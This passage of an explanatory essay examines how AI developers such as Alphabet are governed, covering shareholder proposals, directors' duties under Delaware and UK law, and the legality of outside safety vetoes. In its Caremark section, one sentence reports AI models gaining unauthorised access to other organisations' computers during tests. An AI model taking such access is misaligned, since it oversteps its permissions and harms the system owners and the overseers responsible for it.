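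There is a reasonable case for such a move, because a safety team inside DeepMind answers to the people who have to release Gemini on time, and a team elsewhere in Google might find it easier to tell them to wait. But global affairs has its own reasons to play down bad news. As of April 2026, Walker's responsibilities already included responsible AI development, alongside legal matters and relations with governments. An executive in that position must worry about how regulators and courts will interpret a troubling test result. The staff's concern about access seems more serious to me, whichever manager the team reports to, because people who see a model only shortly before its launch have little time to find its faults.

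### What shareholders asked for

Investors have tried for several years to have AI oversight included in a board committee's written duties. In a proposal published by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024), shareholders asked Alphabet to make its Audit and Compliance Committee clearly responsible for overseeing its AI activities. They could not tell how the board resolved conflicts between Alphabet's AI principles and its financial goals.

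A group of investors made a similar request in 2026, asking that the Audit Committee oversee the responsible development of AI and any risks it posed to human rights. The group included the United Church of Canada's pension plan, represented by SHARE, an organisation that presses companies on behalf of investors. In a press release, SHARE (2026) objected that the board had removed civil and human rights from the old committee's remit in October 2025 without properly explaining why, leaving no committee clearly responsible for them.

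Alphabet's board opposed the proposal, arguing that all the directors oversee AI, including its effects on human rights, and that AI affects so many parts of the business that broad remits work better than a specific one. It also cited the directors' technical expertise. The first argument has some force, since a company whose whole strategy depends on AI would be unwise to leave the subject to three directors. But the full board could keep discussing strategy while a committee checked safety in detail, much as Alphabet's Audit Committee checks the accounts.

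The 2026 ballot included four proposals about AI. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates how they would have done without the insiders' Class B shares.

| Proposal in 2026 | Votes in favour | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Put AI oversight in the Audit Committee's remit | 3.73% | 11.5% |
| Commission an outside assessment of AI-generated misinformation | 9.26% | 28.6% |
| Report on oversight of the data used for AI | 12.21% | 37.6% |
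| Report on water use and AI development | 1.50% | 4.6% |

The estimates assume that every Class B share voted against the proposals. If so, the proposals would have received only about 32 per cent of the vote even if everyone else had supported them. But the oversight proposal would have failed without the founders' votes too, because nearly nine in ten of the other votes did not support it, although almost all of the same shareholders wanted equal voting rights. They may have accepted the board's argument that all the directors should oversee AI, or thought that a committee responsible for the accounts should not do it.

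The proposal on data had received similar support in 2025, with 12.31 per cent. The backers of the misinformation proposal came closest to asking for outside review, but they wanted only an assessment and a public summary. None of the four proposals would have let an outsider block a model or a research project.

The founders' shares also make it harder for investors to keep raising the subject. Under American rules, a company can generally refuse to put a proposal on the ballot again if it won less than 5 per cent of the vote the first time. At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, a proposal needed roughly 15 per cent of the non-Class B votes to reach 5 per cent overall. The oversight proposal fell short, so Alphabet may be able to keep it off the ballot in 2027.

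### Microsoft, Meta and Amazon

SHARE's list of companies that have given a board committee responsibility for AI includes Microsoft and Meta but not Amazon. SHARE was campaigning for a vote at the time, but the investors' proposal to Alphabet also made the comparison with Microsoft, and Alphabet's reply does not dispute it. Naming a committee does not give anyone outside the company a say, but it has some practical value because particular directors then have to ask for information about AI. They will also find it harder to claim later that it was somebody else's job, which matters because directors have a legal duty to monitor serious risks.

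These companies also make their own decisions about releasing models. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each published a safety framework in February 2025 that left the decision on a potentially dangerous model to the company's own leaders. Meta's Oversight Board is an outside body with binding powers, but it rules on posts and accounts on Meta's social networks and has no authority over AI research.

| Company | Board committee responsible for AI | Who can delay a release | Outsiders' formal role in AI research | Who holds the votes |
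|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | None named in a written remit; the full board oversees AI | DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Testing some models, without a veto | Page and Brin, with 52.7% together |
| Microsoft | Yes, according to SHARE | Company executives | No known binding role | Shareholders, with one vote per share |
| Meta | Yes, according to SHARE | Company executives | No known binding role | Mark Zuckerberg, with a majority |
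| Amazon | Not on SHARE's list | Company executives | No known binding role | Shareholders, with one vote per share |

The last column matters most to anyone who wants to change the arrangements in the others. At Meta, as at Alphabet, outside control of research would need the founders' consent. Microsoft and Amazon have no shareholder close to a majority, so the large investment funds that own much of their stock could in principle elect directors who favoured outside control. The funds may not want to do so, since most outside shareholders at Alphabet did not support even a modest change to one committee's remit.

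## Do duties to shareholders forbid putting safety before profit?

The law mostly allows directors of a company that is staying in business to put safety before profit, although many people believe directors must maximise profit. Delaware directors must try to increase the company's value for its shareholders over the long term, but they have wide discretion over how to do it, and an unsafe product can destroy a lot of value. However, they may not knowingly sacrifice that value for somebody else's benefit. That limit could still matter for AI, because some accidents might harm outsiders far more than they harm the company responsible.

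### The cases behind the claim

The best-known authority is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Company*, a 1919 decision of the Michigan Supreme Court. The company had a surplus of more than $100 million, but Henry Ford, who held 58 per cent of the shares, stopped paying special dividends. He said shareholders had already made enough and he wanted to spend the money on cheaper cars and more jobs. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company and had started a rival, sued. The court held that a business corporation exists primarily for its shareholders' profit, and ordered the company to pay a dividend of about $19 million. But the judges refused to block its expensive new factory, saying they were not business experts, and Michigan decisions do not bind Delaware's courts.

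The leading Delaware case is about craigslist, which publishes most classified advertisements for free. In 2004 eBay paid $32 million for a deal that gave it 28.4 per cent of the company. Craig Newmark, the founder, and James Buckmaster, the chief executive, owned the rest. Three years later eBay launched a competing site in the United States, as its contract allowed. Newmark and Buckmaster responded with several defensive measures, including a rights plan, or poison pill, that restricted eBay from buying more shares and from selling its whole stake to a single buyer. They argued that the plan would protect craigslist's public-service culture from a future owner after they died.

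In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the judge, Chandler (2010), cancelled the rights plan. He could not accept a policy that "specifically, clearly, and admittedly" rejected the aim of making a for-profit company as valuable as possible to its stockholders. He did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements; eBay had challenged only the defensive measures. Judges review a rights plan more strictly than an ordinary business decision because directors may be using it to protect themselves, so Newmark and Buckmaster had to prove that the plan was reasonable. They made no serious attempt to show that craigslist's culture would ever benefit shareholders. Chandler added that nobody could have objected if the two men had been the only shareholders affected.

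Directors have the least freedom when they are selling the company. *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (Laster, 2024) describes the case of Revlon, a cosmetics company that became a takeover target in the 1980s. Pantry Pride offered $56.25 a share and announced that it would top any competing bid. Revlon's board accepted $57.25 from a private equity firm, Forstmann Little, on terms that discouraged further bids, partly because Forstmann had promised to support the price of notes that Revlon had recently issued to some of its shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty, because once they had decided to sell, they were "auctioneers charged with getting the best price for the stockholders".

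An ordinary company that is up for a cash sale therefore could not accept a lower bid in exchange for the buyer's promise of an independent safety board. But postponing a model does not put a company up for sale, so its directors may still help customers, employees or the public if shareholders can expect some benefit in return.

### Why judges rarely overturn a safety decision

Delaware judges distinguish what directors ought to do from how closely a court will check that they did it. Directors ought to seek long-term value for shareholders, but when a shareholder challenges an ordinary business decision, the court starts with a presumption in the directors' favour, known as the business judgment rule, and will not overturn the decision if it has any rational business purpose.

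Chandler explains that a shareholder can overcome the presumption by showing that most of the directors who approved the decision had a personal interest in it, were not fully informed, or acted in bad faith. The directors must then prove that the decision was entirely fair, which is much harder. Showing that another decision would have made more money is not enough. In a recent case, *DSM HoldCo v. Demoulas*, Laster applied the rule to a family business whose board had suspended and then dismissed its chief executive. According to Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule*, the rule protects such decisions if the directors act in good faith and for a rational business purpose. A board that replaced a chief executive for ignoring safety tests could expect similar protection.

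Directors can also choose how far ahead to look. In *McRitchie*, Laster writes that they "can and should" consider effects on society when judging what will make the company valuable in the long term, because a company that keeps causing serious harm may become a pariah. A board can accept a sure loss this quarter in return for customers' trust in ten years. Since nobody can prove in court what that trust will be worth, a shareholder has little chance of showing that the choice was irrational.

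Even careless directors rarely have to pay damages. Under section 102(b)(7) of Delaware's corporation law, a charter can protect directors from personal liability for breaching their duty of care, and most large companies' charters do so. A director who barely read a test report and voted for a pointless delay would usually owe no damages. The protection does not cover disloyalty, bad faith or knowingly breaking the law, and a judge can still block a decision.

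### A three-month delay

The following example uses invented numbers. An ordinary Delaware company is about to release a new model, but a safety test shows the model could help an amateur break into a hospital's computers. Fixing the problem would take three months and cost $500 million in lost sales. The company's experts estimate a 5 per cent chance of a serious attack if it releases the model now, and 1 per cent if it waits. An attack would cause $15 billion in damage.

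Whether the delay saves the company more than it costs depends on how much of that damage the company would bear. The table compares the company's expected costs if it would bear all $15 billion with its expected costs if it would bear only $1 billion and hospitals and patients would bear the rest.

| | Release now | Delay three months |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a serious attack | 5% | 1% |
| Company's expected cost if it bears all $15 billion | $750 million | $150 million + $500 million = $650 million |
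| Company's expected cost if it bears only $1 billion | $50 million | $10 million + $500 million = $510 million |

If the company would bear all of the damage, the delay saves shareholders an expected $100 million, and a lawsuit against the directors would be hopeless. The board would almost certainly win even if the experts thought waiting would reduce the risk only to 2 per cent. The delay would then cost $500 million and avoid $450 million of expected damage, but the directors could reasonably think the estimates left out lost customers, departing researchers or stricter regulation. They do not have to be right, as long as they honestly believe this and have a rational basis for it.

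A good record would make the decision to delay easier to defend. The minutes should show that the directors received the test results and cost estimate in time to read them, questioned the engineers, and considered cheaper options, such as releasing the model only to a few trusted customers. They should also state how the delay serves the company, set a date for a new test, and record any director's conflict of interest, such as a large investment in a competitor that would gain from the delay. Shareholders who suspect wrongdoing usually begin by asking for the company's records. Since Delaware changed its law in 2025, they can generally inspect only formal documents, such as minutes and papers prepared for the board, so a reason recorded there helps the directors more than one recalled later.

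The delay is harder to defend if the company would bear only $1 billion of the damage. Delaying would then cost shareholders an expected $460 million more than releasing the model, although it would still be better for society as a whole. The board could defend the delay by citing harms to the company that the estimate omits, provided the directors really believe those harms exist. The directors could lose the case if they recorded that they expected the delay to leave shareholders worse off even in the long run, but chose it because the public mattered more. A judge could treat this as a deliberate breach of the duty of loyalty, in which case the charter would not protect them from damages.

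Directors also could not safely invent a business reason afterwards. In the craigslist case, Chandler heard the two directors testify and concluded that they had wanted to punish eBay, then "cloaked this decision in the language of culture". Directors who sincerely put the public first therefore take the greatest legal risk when they are most candid about their motives. In practice, most can honestly cite both the public's interest and the company's, because a company that helps criminals attack hospitals is likely to suffer for it.

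The business judgment rule would usually protect the opposite decision as well. If the directors studied the same test, believed the safeguards were good enough and released the model on time without breaking any law, a shareholder would struggle to hold them liable after an attack. The law usually neither requires nor forbids a risky launch.

### The duty to watch for danger

Directors face more legal risk if they never find out about the failed test. Under the *Caremark* decision of 1996, they must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious problems to the board, and must not knowingly ignore the warnings they receive. Akin Gump's *Does AI Care About Caremark?* explains that a breach counts as disloyalty, so directors can be personally liable even if the company's charter protects them from damages for carelessness. Shareholders seldom win these cases. A judge quoted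 in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors' Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law".

*Marchand v. Barnhill*, a 2019 Delaware Supreme Court decision, gave shareholders more hope. In 2015 ice cream from Blue Bell Creameries infected customers with listeria, a dangerous bacterium, and three people died. The company recalled all its products, shut every plant and laid off more than a third of its workers, according to the decision. Jack Marchand, a shareholder, inspected the company's records and sued. Managers had received ten reports of listeria in the year before the outbreak, according to VanHofwegen's summary for law students, *Marchand v. Barnhill*, but Marchand alleged that none had reached the board and that the board's minutes never mentioned them.

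The trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously revived it. It held that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors needed their own way of monitoring it and could not leave it entirely to managers. The decision did not settle whether the directors were liable. The trial took place in March 2026 and was the first on a *Caremark* claim. According to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), the directors would very probably win, though their testimony about how warnings reached the board had surprised the court.

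Two lawsuits against Boeing's directors show how much a reporting system matters. After two 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee safety. A Delaware judge let the case go ahead, and it ended in one of the largest settlements of its kind, according to *Duty of Oversight* (2026), a post on a website for corporate lawyers. The board also set up a committee on aerospace safety. In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew out of a Boeing plane above Portland, Oregon, and shareholders sued again. They accused directors and officers of ignoring "dozens of alleged red flags", according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026). In August 2026 the court dismissed the second suit because the board had robust reporting systems and had used its business judgement.

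The plaintiffs also complained that the board kept its production targets despite knowing about safety risks. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) explains that this was not enough to show bad faith, because the board knew only of general risks and the plaintiffs had not alleged that the targets broke the law. An AI company's board could probably defend an aggressive launch schedule in the same way. The duty to monitor requires directors to learn about serious dangers and respond in good faith, but leaves them a good deal of freedom to accept those dangers.

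Some oversight suits still get past the first stage. In September 2025 the court let most of a claim proceed against former directors and officers of the drug company Teligent for failing to oversee compliance with Food and Drug Administration rules (Bonadurer, *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case*). In a 2026 ruling about workplace sexual misconduct, the court held that directors and senior officers may be liable if they fail to respond in good faith to clear warnings (Akin Gump, *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support...*, 2026).

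As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about the risks of AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). A laboratory whose main product is a powerful model resembles Blue Bell, since one disaster could ruin it. A shareholder could reasonably argue that tests for dangerous abilities are mission critical and that the board must see the results. But food and drug companies must follow detailed safety rules, so a shareholder can point to specific violations. AI developers have fewer such rules, so more of their decisions look like ordinary business risks.

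Directors would be in a weaker position after a specific warning. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have already gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. If a board heard about such an incident and did nothing, it would have trouble arguing after the next one that it knew only of general risks. Alphabet's directors could point to the full board's regular discussions of AI. The confusion over which committee handles AI risks would probably not amount to bad faith by itself, but a plaintiff would use it if a serious warning had reached a committee but not the board.

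These suits do little for the victims, because a shareholder brings them on the company's behalf and any damages normally go to the company. Marchand's case is about the harm the outbreak did to Blue Bell, and the families of those who died cannot recover their own losses through it.

### When shareholders bear the harm too

Most large investors own shares in hundreds of companies, so an AI accident that damaged hospitals, banks and power stations could cost them more than they gained from the AI developer. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, sued its directors and Mark Zuckerberg on similar grounds. Institutional investors held about 75 per cent of Meta's publicly traded shares. McRitchie argued that most of Meta's shareholders therefore depended on the whole economy, and that the directors were failing them by pursuing Meta's profits at everybody else's expense.

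Laster dismissed the case in 2024. In deciding whether to dismiss it, he had to assume that McRitchie's allegations about Meta were true. One was that internal research had linked Instagram to worse body-image problems in one in three teenage girls, but the company took no action because it wanted more young users. Even so, he held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company. Under that rule, a pension fund that owns shares in both an AI developer and a hospital chain has no claim against the developer's directors for losses on its hospital shares.

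McRitchie's strongest argument was about externalities, the costs that a company imposes on others. Laster gave the example of a factory that saves money by polluting, whose owners keep all the savings but suffer only a little of the pollution. He agreed that this was a serious problem but thought company law was the wrong way to address it. If Delaware imposed strict social duties, companies that disliked them could incorporate in another state. He also cited the legal scholars Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, who point out that an investor with shares in competing companies may gain if they all produce less and charge more. An investor in every leading AI company might welcome a slower race, but also higher prices.

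Governments would therefore have to control most of these harms through regulation, which directors must obey even when breaking the law would be profitable. Delaware judges do not let directors treat a fine as just another business cost. In the words of an earlier decision that Laster quotes, "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." If a regulator banned the release of models that failed a hospital-hacking test, directors could not loyally release one and pay the penalty. Without such a ban, the $14 billion of damage to outsiders counts in an ordinary company only as far as it affects the company's own value.

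A company can choose a different rule in its charter. Laster suggests that the charter could limit the company to businesses that do not profit at the economy's expense, or direct the board to serve shareholders as diversified investors. McRitchie wanted the court to impose such a duty on Meta, whose charter had no such provision. At a company like Meta or Alphabet, the founders' votes would decide whether to adopt one.

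### Who counts in a subsidiary?

The directors of a wholly owned subsidiary have only one shareholder to consider. The main Delaware authority is *Anadarko Petroleum v. Panhandle Eastern* (1988). Panhandle, a pipeline company, planned to distribute the shares of Anadarko, its wholly owned oil and gas subsidiary, to its own shareholders. Shortly before the distribution, while Panhandle still controlled Anadarko's board, the two companies changed their contracts in Panhandle's favour. Anadarko sued after it became independent and lost. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors of a solvent, wholly owned subsidiary need only manage it in the best interests of the parent and the parent's shareholders, so Anadarko's directors had owed no duty to the people about to become its shareholders.

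When a laboratory belongs to a larger group, the parent company decides how much weight safety gets. If Alphabet wanted a Delaware subsidiary to postpone a model, the subsidiary's directors could do so without worrying about the subsidiary's own profits. They could advise Alphabet against a lawful launch it wanted, but they would have no other shareholders to protect. Even a signed plan to make the laboratory independent would not change their duties until the new owners received their shares.

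British law applies to DeepMind's own company, and its wording seems more favourable to outsiders. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires a director to act in the way he or she believes in good faith is most likely to promote the company's success for the benefit of its members as a whole. While pursuing that aim, the director must have regard to long-term consequences, employees, relations with suppliers and customers, the community and the environment, the company's reputation, and fairness between members. But directors may conclude that other factors outweigh these.

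In a wholly owned subsidiary, the only member is the parent. DeepMind states that its directors considered all of these factors during 2024, and that it handles relations with outside groups partly at Alphabet group level. It also describes its mission as building AI responsibly to benefit humanity, but that mission would change the directors' legal duty only if the company's constitution made it one of the company's purposes. Section 172 requires directors of a company with purposes other than its members' benefit to pursue those purposes instead of, or alongside, that benefit. The global interest company that DeepMind's founders proposed could have used this rule to put the public first.

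Outsiders cannot enforce section 172. Directors owe the duty to the company, and a shareholder needs a court's permission to sue on its behalf. In 2023 the High Court refused to let ClientEarth, an environmental group with 27 shares in Shell, sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy. The judge was unwilling to second-guess how they had balanced the competing considerations. A campaign group could not even apply for permission to sue DeepMind's British directors, because Alphabet's group holds all of the company's shares.

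### What changes in a public benefit corporation

The three-month delay would be much easier to justify at a PBC. Its directors must weigh other people's interests as well as shareholders' returns, so they could directly count the $14 billion of damage to hospitals and patients, and record in the minutes that they had accepted a loss to shareholders to avoid it. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design Anthropic's governance, gives the company's public benefit as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

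Directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) also have more freedom when they sell the company. According to the law firm Cooley, a court held in 2026 that the *Revlon* duty to get the best price does not apply to a PBC. A PBC's board could therefore consider a bidder's safety record as well as its price.

The law does not fix how much weight directors must give each interest. A PBC's board could decide that the model's benefits to medicine outweighed the danger shown by the failed hospital test, and release it. Under section 365 of Delaware's corporation law, directors satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and at least some people of ordinary, sound judgement would approve it. This standard is close to the business judgment rule, so the PBC form mainly protects directors who want to be cautious and does little to make others cautious.

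Section 367 sets the minimum holding shareholders need before they can sue to enforce the balance. In an unlisted company, the plaintiffs must together own at least 2 per cent of the shares. In a company listed on a national stock exchange, they need 2 per cent or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. For a PBC worth $200 billion, the minimum would be $4 billion while the company was unlisted but only $2 million once it was listed. A well-funded charity could afford the smaller stake. To sue on the company's behalf, it would generally need to have owned shares when the directors made the decision. It would still have to show that no sensible person could approve the decision.

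Directors owe the public no duty, even if the charter names all of humanity as the beneficiary, so the public cannot sue to enforce one. If anybody affected could sue, the company might face lawsuits whatever it did, and few investors would put money into it. Patients waiting for a new drug might want a model released at once, for example, while hospitals worried about hackers might want it delayed, and both could claim to speak for the public. But the rule leaves the people most exposed to the risk relying on investors, who may be content with the profits. A PBC must report on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need only send the report to shareholders. A hospital that suffered an attack could sue the company under ordinary law if it could prove that the company was legally responsible, but unless it also owned enough shares, it could not ask a court to decide whether the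 directors had given patients' safety proper weight.

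## Can a company lawfully give an outsider a veto?

A Delaware company can lawfully give an outsider a veto over its AI releases, but the veto has to be in the right document. The main legal obstacle is a rule about who manages the company, which is separate from the directors' duty to seek value for shareholders. Whether a veto complies with this rule doesn't depend on whether it makes or loses them money. Until 2024, the safest place for a veto was the company's charter. Since then, a board has also been able to grant one in a contract with a shareholder, without asking the other shareholders.

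### Who manages the company

Section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law requires a company's "business and affairs" to be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors", unless the corporation law or the company's charter provides otherwise. In his *Moelis* decision, Laster gives the example of a charter that let a company's general counsel settle deadlocks between directors, an arrangement the Delaware Supreme Court upheld in 1966.

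Suppose a board instead signs a contract with an outside safety institute and promises not to release any model without the institute's consent. A shareholder who sues need only show that the directors gave away a decision the law assigns to them, whether or not the contract loses money. The business judgment rule is little help to the directors, because it protects decisions that they have the power to make. Delaware courts ask first whether the company had the power to act, and then whether the directors used that power loyally. Laster traces this two-part test to the legal scholar Adolf Berle.

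### The founder with eighteen vetoes

Ken Moelis took his investment bank, Moelis & Company, public in April 2014. The day before its shares began trading, the company signed the agreement that gave him his eighteen consent rights. The company needed his consent to borrow more than $20 million, appoint or remove senior officers, adopt the annual budget, pay a dividend or change its name. Other clauses were meant to ensure that his candidates held a majority of board seats. Moelis kept these rights as he sold shares. By the time of Laster's decision in February 2024, he owned about 6.5 per cent of the equity and had 40.4 per cent of the votes.

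A shareholder challenged the agreement in 2023. The company replied that every contract limits a board. An exclusive supply agreement, for example, stops a company from buying elsewhere, and a bank loan may penalise it for paying dividends. The company argued that since nobody thinks those contracts are illegal, a court had no principled way to strike down this one. Laster answered that people can tell a housecat from a lion even though both have claws, and that judges draw this kind of distinction all the time.

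Under his test, a court first asks whether a contract is part of the company's internal governance or a commercial deal with an outside party. The Moelis agreement was plainly about governance. The only parties were the company, its founder and entities he controlled. The agreement had no underlying commercial transaction and no fixed end, and the board could not terminate it. If a contract is about governance and is not in the charter, the court then asks whether it stops directors "in a very substantial way" from using their own judgement on management matters.

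The eighteen consent rights failed this test when Laster considered them together, because the board could do almost nothing without Moelis's approval. The company argued that a veto left the directors free to think and propose. Laster replied that this would make them like managers bringing options to a board, with Moelis as the board. He also struck down clauses that required the directors to recommend Moelis's candidates and fill vacancies with them, but he let Moelis keep the right to propose candidates.

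Laster did not decide whether a smaller set of vetoes would have been lawful. A veto over the release of dangerous models would be much narrower than the eighteen vetoes at Moelis. But at a company whose only business is AI, releasing a new model may be the board's most important decision, so a court could still find that the veto substantially limited the directors.

Making the outsider an independent expert does not solve the problem. Laster describes a 1949 case in which directors had agreed to exchange their company's shares for another business's shares, at a ratio an appraiser would set within fixed limits. The judge held that the directors had to have the final say. In a 1999 merger dispute, a board had promised not to talk to rival bidders unless its lawyers advised that its duties required it to. The judge thought the promise was probably invalid because it let the lawyers decide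 what the directors' duties were. The legislature later allowed companies to rely on outside valuations when they issue shares, but that change did not cover other decisions. A panel of excellent safety researchers with a binding vote could have faced the same objection as the appraiser.

A company cannot make a private contract part of its charter just by mentioning it there. N-able, a software company, had given two private equity firms, Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo, the right to block large acquisitions, heavy borrowing and the dismissal of its chief executive. A few provisions of N-able's charter were "subject to" this agreement, and the company argued that the charter therefore included it. Laster (2024) rejected that argument in *Seavitt v. N-Able, Inc.* A charter is a public document, and changing it takes a recommendation by the board followed by a shareholder vote. If a charter could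 include a private contract by reference, the company and the investors who signed the contract could change the charter by amending the contract, without a vote of the other shareholders. A company that wants a safety veto in its charter therefore has to write out the veto there.

### What happened on appeal

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the *Moelis* decision in January 2026 (Hoggatt, Hoschander and Goudiss, 2026, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Invalidation Of Stockholder Agreement*). It held that the shareholder had sued too late, nine years after the company signed the agreement, and did not decide whether the founder's vetoes had been lawful.

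Delay mattered because the law treats void and voidable acts differently. A void act is one the company has no power to do, so delay cannot make it valid. A voidable act is one the company could have done properly, and people who know about it and do nothing can lose the right to object. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026) explains that the court treated the challenged clauses as voidable to the extent that they conflicted with the board's authority. As Laster had pointed out, Moelis could have obtained most of the same powers through the charter.

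The ruling will make it harder for shareholders to challenge such agreements as invalid on their face, according to Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (2026). It has already affected a similar case, *Wagner v. BRP Group*, where the shareholder conceded that her general challenges were now too late but argued that she could still attack particular uses of the agreement. The Supreme Court ruled in May 2026, and her challenge ended as the one in *Moelis* had, according to *Stockholders Agreement Challenge Ends Like Moelis* (2026). A safety veto that has stood unchallenged for years would therefore be fairly secure. Opponents of a new veto would have good reason to sue quickly, because it would not yet have this protection.

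### What the 2024 law allows

In the summer of 2024, before the appeal was decided, Delaware's legislature added section 122(18) to the corporation law through *An Act To Amend Title 8 Of The Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2024). The section took effect on 1 August 2024 and also covers older contracts, except where a lawsuit was already pending.

The section begins "Notwithstanding § 141(a)", so it overrides the rule that defeated Moelis. It lets a company make contracts with "one or more current or prospective stockholders", or with people who own shares through somebody else, "in its or their capacity as such". The other party must therefore be an investor, or about to become one, and must be dealing with the company in that role. Courts can look past a contract's title. In *Masimo v. Kiani*, according to *Delaware Chancery Decision Finds CEO Employment Agreement was a Stockholder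 Agreement* (2026), a judge applied the section to a company founder's employment agreement.

The company must get something in return, though not necessarily money, and the board decides the minimum. A shareholder might promise to buy more shares, or not to sell the ones it has. According to the bill's official synopsis, arrangements for which the company receives nothing remain subject to the older case law.

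In exchange, the company can make several kinds of promise. Clause (a) lets it restrict or prohibit its own future actions, for example by promising never to release a model that has failed a particular test. Clause (b) lets it require the consent of "one or more persons or bodies" before it acts, which is an ordinary veto. Clause (c) lets it promise that the company, its directors or its shareholders will take or refrain from taking certain actions. An investor could use clause (c) to make the company devote a fixed share of its computing power to safety research, but also to make it release a model by a certain date.

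Under the section, a company need not honour a contract term that conflicts with its charter or that would be illegal if the charter contained it. Laster notes in *Moelis* that even a charter cannot give directors permanent tenure, so a contract cannot do so either. A standard charter clause under which the board manages the company does not block these contracts, but shareholders can adopt a clause that expressly forbids them.

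The synopsis adds that the section allows remedies only against the company, so a contract under it cannot make directors pay personally for ignoring a veto. Directors still owe fiduciary duties when they decide whether to sign the contract and, later, whether to perform or break it. But directors who made a valid contract in good faith are normally held to it. In Laster's words, quoted from an earlier decision, their duties do not give them "Houdini-like powers to escape from valid contracts". If they signed disloyally, a court can set the contract aside.

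### Could a panel without shares hold the veto?

An independent safety panel would probably not want to own shares in the company, since they would give its members a reason to approve profitable models. Section 122(18) probably does not require the panel to own any. The company must make the contract with a shareholder, but the required consent can apparently come from someone else, because clause (b) refers to "persons or bodies" and says only that these "may include" directors and shareholders. A foundation that owned shares in an AI company could therefore sign an agreement under which a separate panel of scientists had to approve each release.

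No Delaware court is known to have ruled on an arrangement like this. A shareholder challenging it might argue that the foundation was acting as a safety campaigner and only nominally as an investor. That argument would be easier to rebut if the foundation had made a substantial investment at a fair price and had insisted on the veto partly to protect it. If the foundation had bought a single share just for this arrangement, the purchase would look more like a pretext.

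Enforcing the panel's decision would be harder than giving it the right to decide. The panel would not be a party to the contract, so if the company ignored a refusal, the foundation would normally have to sue. The foundation and the company could also agree to drop the panel. The contract could deal with both problems by giving the panel the right to sue and requiring its consent to any change. A foundation with a small stake might lose almost nothing when the company released a dangerous model, so damages would be a weak deterrent. The panel would therefore need a court order before the launch, and to get one it would need advance notice of each release and enough money to hire lawyers.

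The company could instead contract directly with a panel that owned no shares. According to the synopsis, companies can still use their general power to make contracts under section 122(13) to agree similar terms with outsiders. But that power does not override section 141(a), so Laster's test would presumably still apply. The Supreme Court reversed his decision because of the delay and did not rule on the test itself.

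### The argument over the new law

Both houses of the Delaware legislature approved the bill overwhelmingly. According to Stradley Ronon's *Delaware Legislature Adopts Controversial DGCL Amendments*, the state's corporate lawyers argued bitterly behind the scenes with opponents of any change.

The main objection to the new section concerns the other shareholders, who elect directors to run the company. A contract they never voted on can leave those directors with much less to decide. Laster's two decisions also show how long an investor can keep such power while selling its shares. At N-able, the private equity firms could use their vetoes as long as they jointly held 30 per cent of the stock. In a LinkedIn post, *What Do You See In Section 122(18)?*, Laster raises the further difficulty, which surprised him, that the section's wording seems to let a company promise that shareholders will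 do something even if they are not parties to the contract.

Supporters could point out that companies had been signing these agreements for years, and that people who bought shares when Moelis & Company went public had notice of its agreement. Delaware generally lets experienced investors make their own bargains. It already allowed the same vetoes in a charter or through a special class of preferred stock, so requiring a particular document might look like formalism. Jones Day says the amendment resolved the uncertainty caused by Laster's decision.

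Much of the disagreement is about how much protection a shareholder vote provides. It adds little at a company where the founders hold most of the votes, because they can approve whatever they have already agreed to. At Microsoft or Amazon, it could stop a board from quietly giving one large investor control over AI releases. The change makes a cautious outside panel easier to create, but it doesn't especially favor safety oversight, because a chip supplier or cloud company that holds shares and wants models released faster can use it too.

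### How a valid veto can be misused

The holder of a lawful veto can still be liable for using it badly. Porsche invested $2.9 million in Zync, a startup that made entertainment software for cars, and received 5 per cent of its equity. Porsche could choose one of Zync's three directors, and it appointed one of its own employees. Zync needed that director's approval to issue shares or debt, merge or amend its charter.

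In *Zync, Inc. v. Porsche Investments Management, S.A.*, Laster (2026) had to treat the allegations in Zync's complaint as true at that stage. According to the complaint, the director would not approve anything without instructions from Porsche, and in 2022 he blocked a $10 million financing after months of delay. He then got Zync to hand over drafts of a confidential contract with Mercedes by suggesting that Porsche might lend it money, but no loan came. A private equity firm offered another rescue, but Porsche would not let the director approve it unless the firm covered Porsche and the director against any damages. The firm refused, and Zync shut down. Its founder believes that Porsche buys into startups cheaply and then blocks their other funding to control or suppress their technology.

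In May 2026 Laster refused to dismiss the case. He held that the director might have breached his duty of loyalty, and that Porsche might be liable for helping him do so and for breaking the implied promise of good faith in its own contract. Weinstein, Richter and colleagues explain in *Chancery Finds Potential Liability for Blocking Company Financings Despite Contractual Veto Rights* that Porsche could selfishly refuse a financing because the terms were too expensive or bad for its own interests. But it could not use the veto "for the sole purpose of harming the Company". The claims have not been proven yet, and Porsche may still win.

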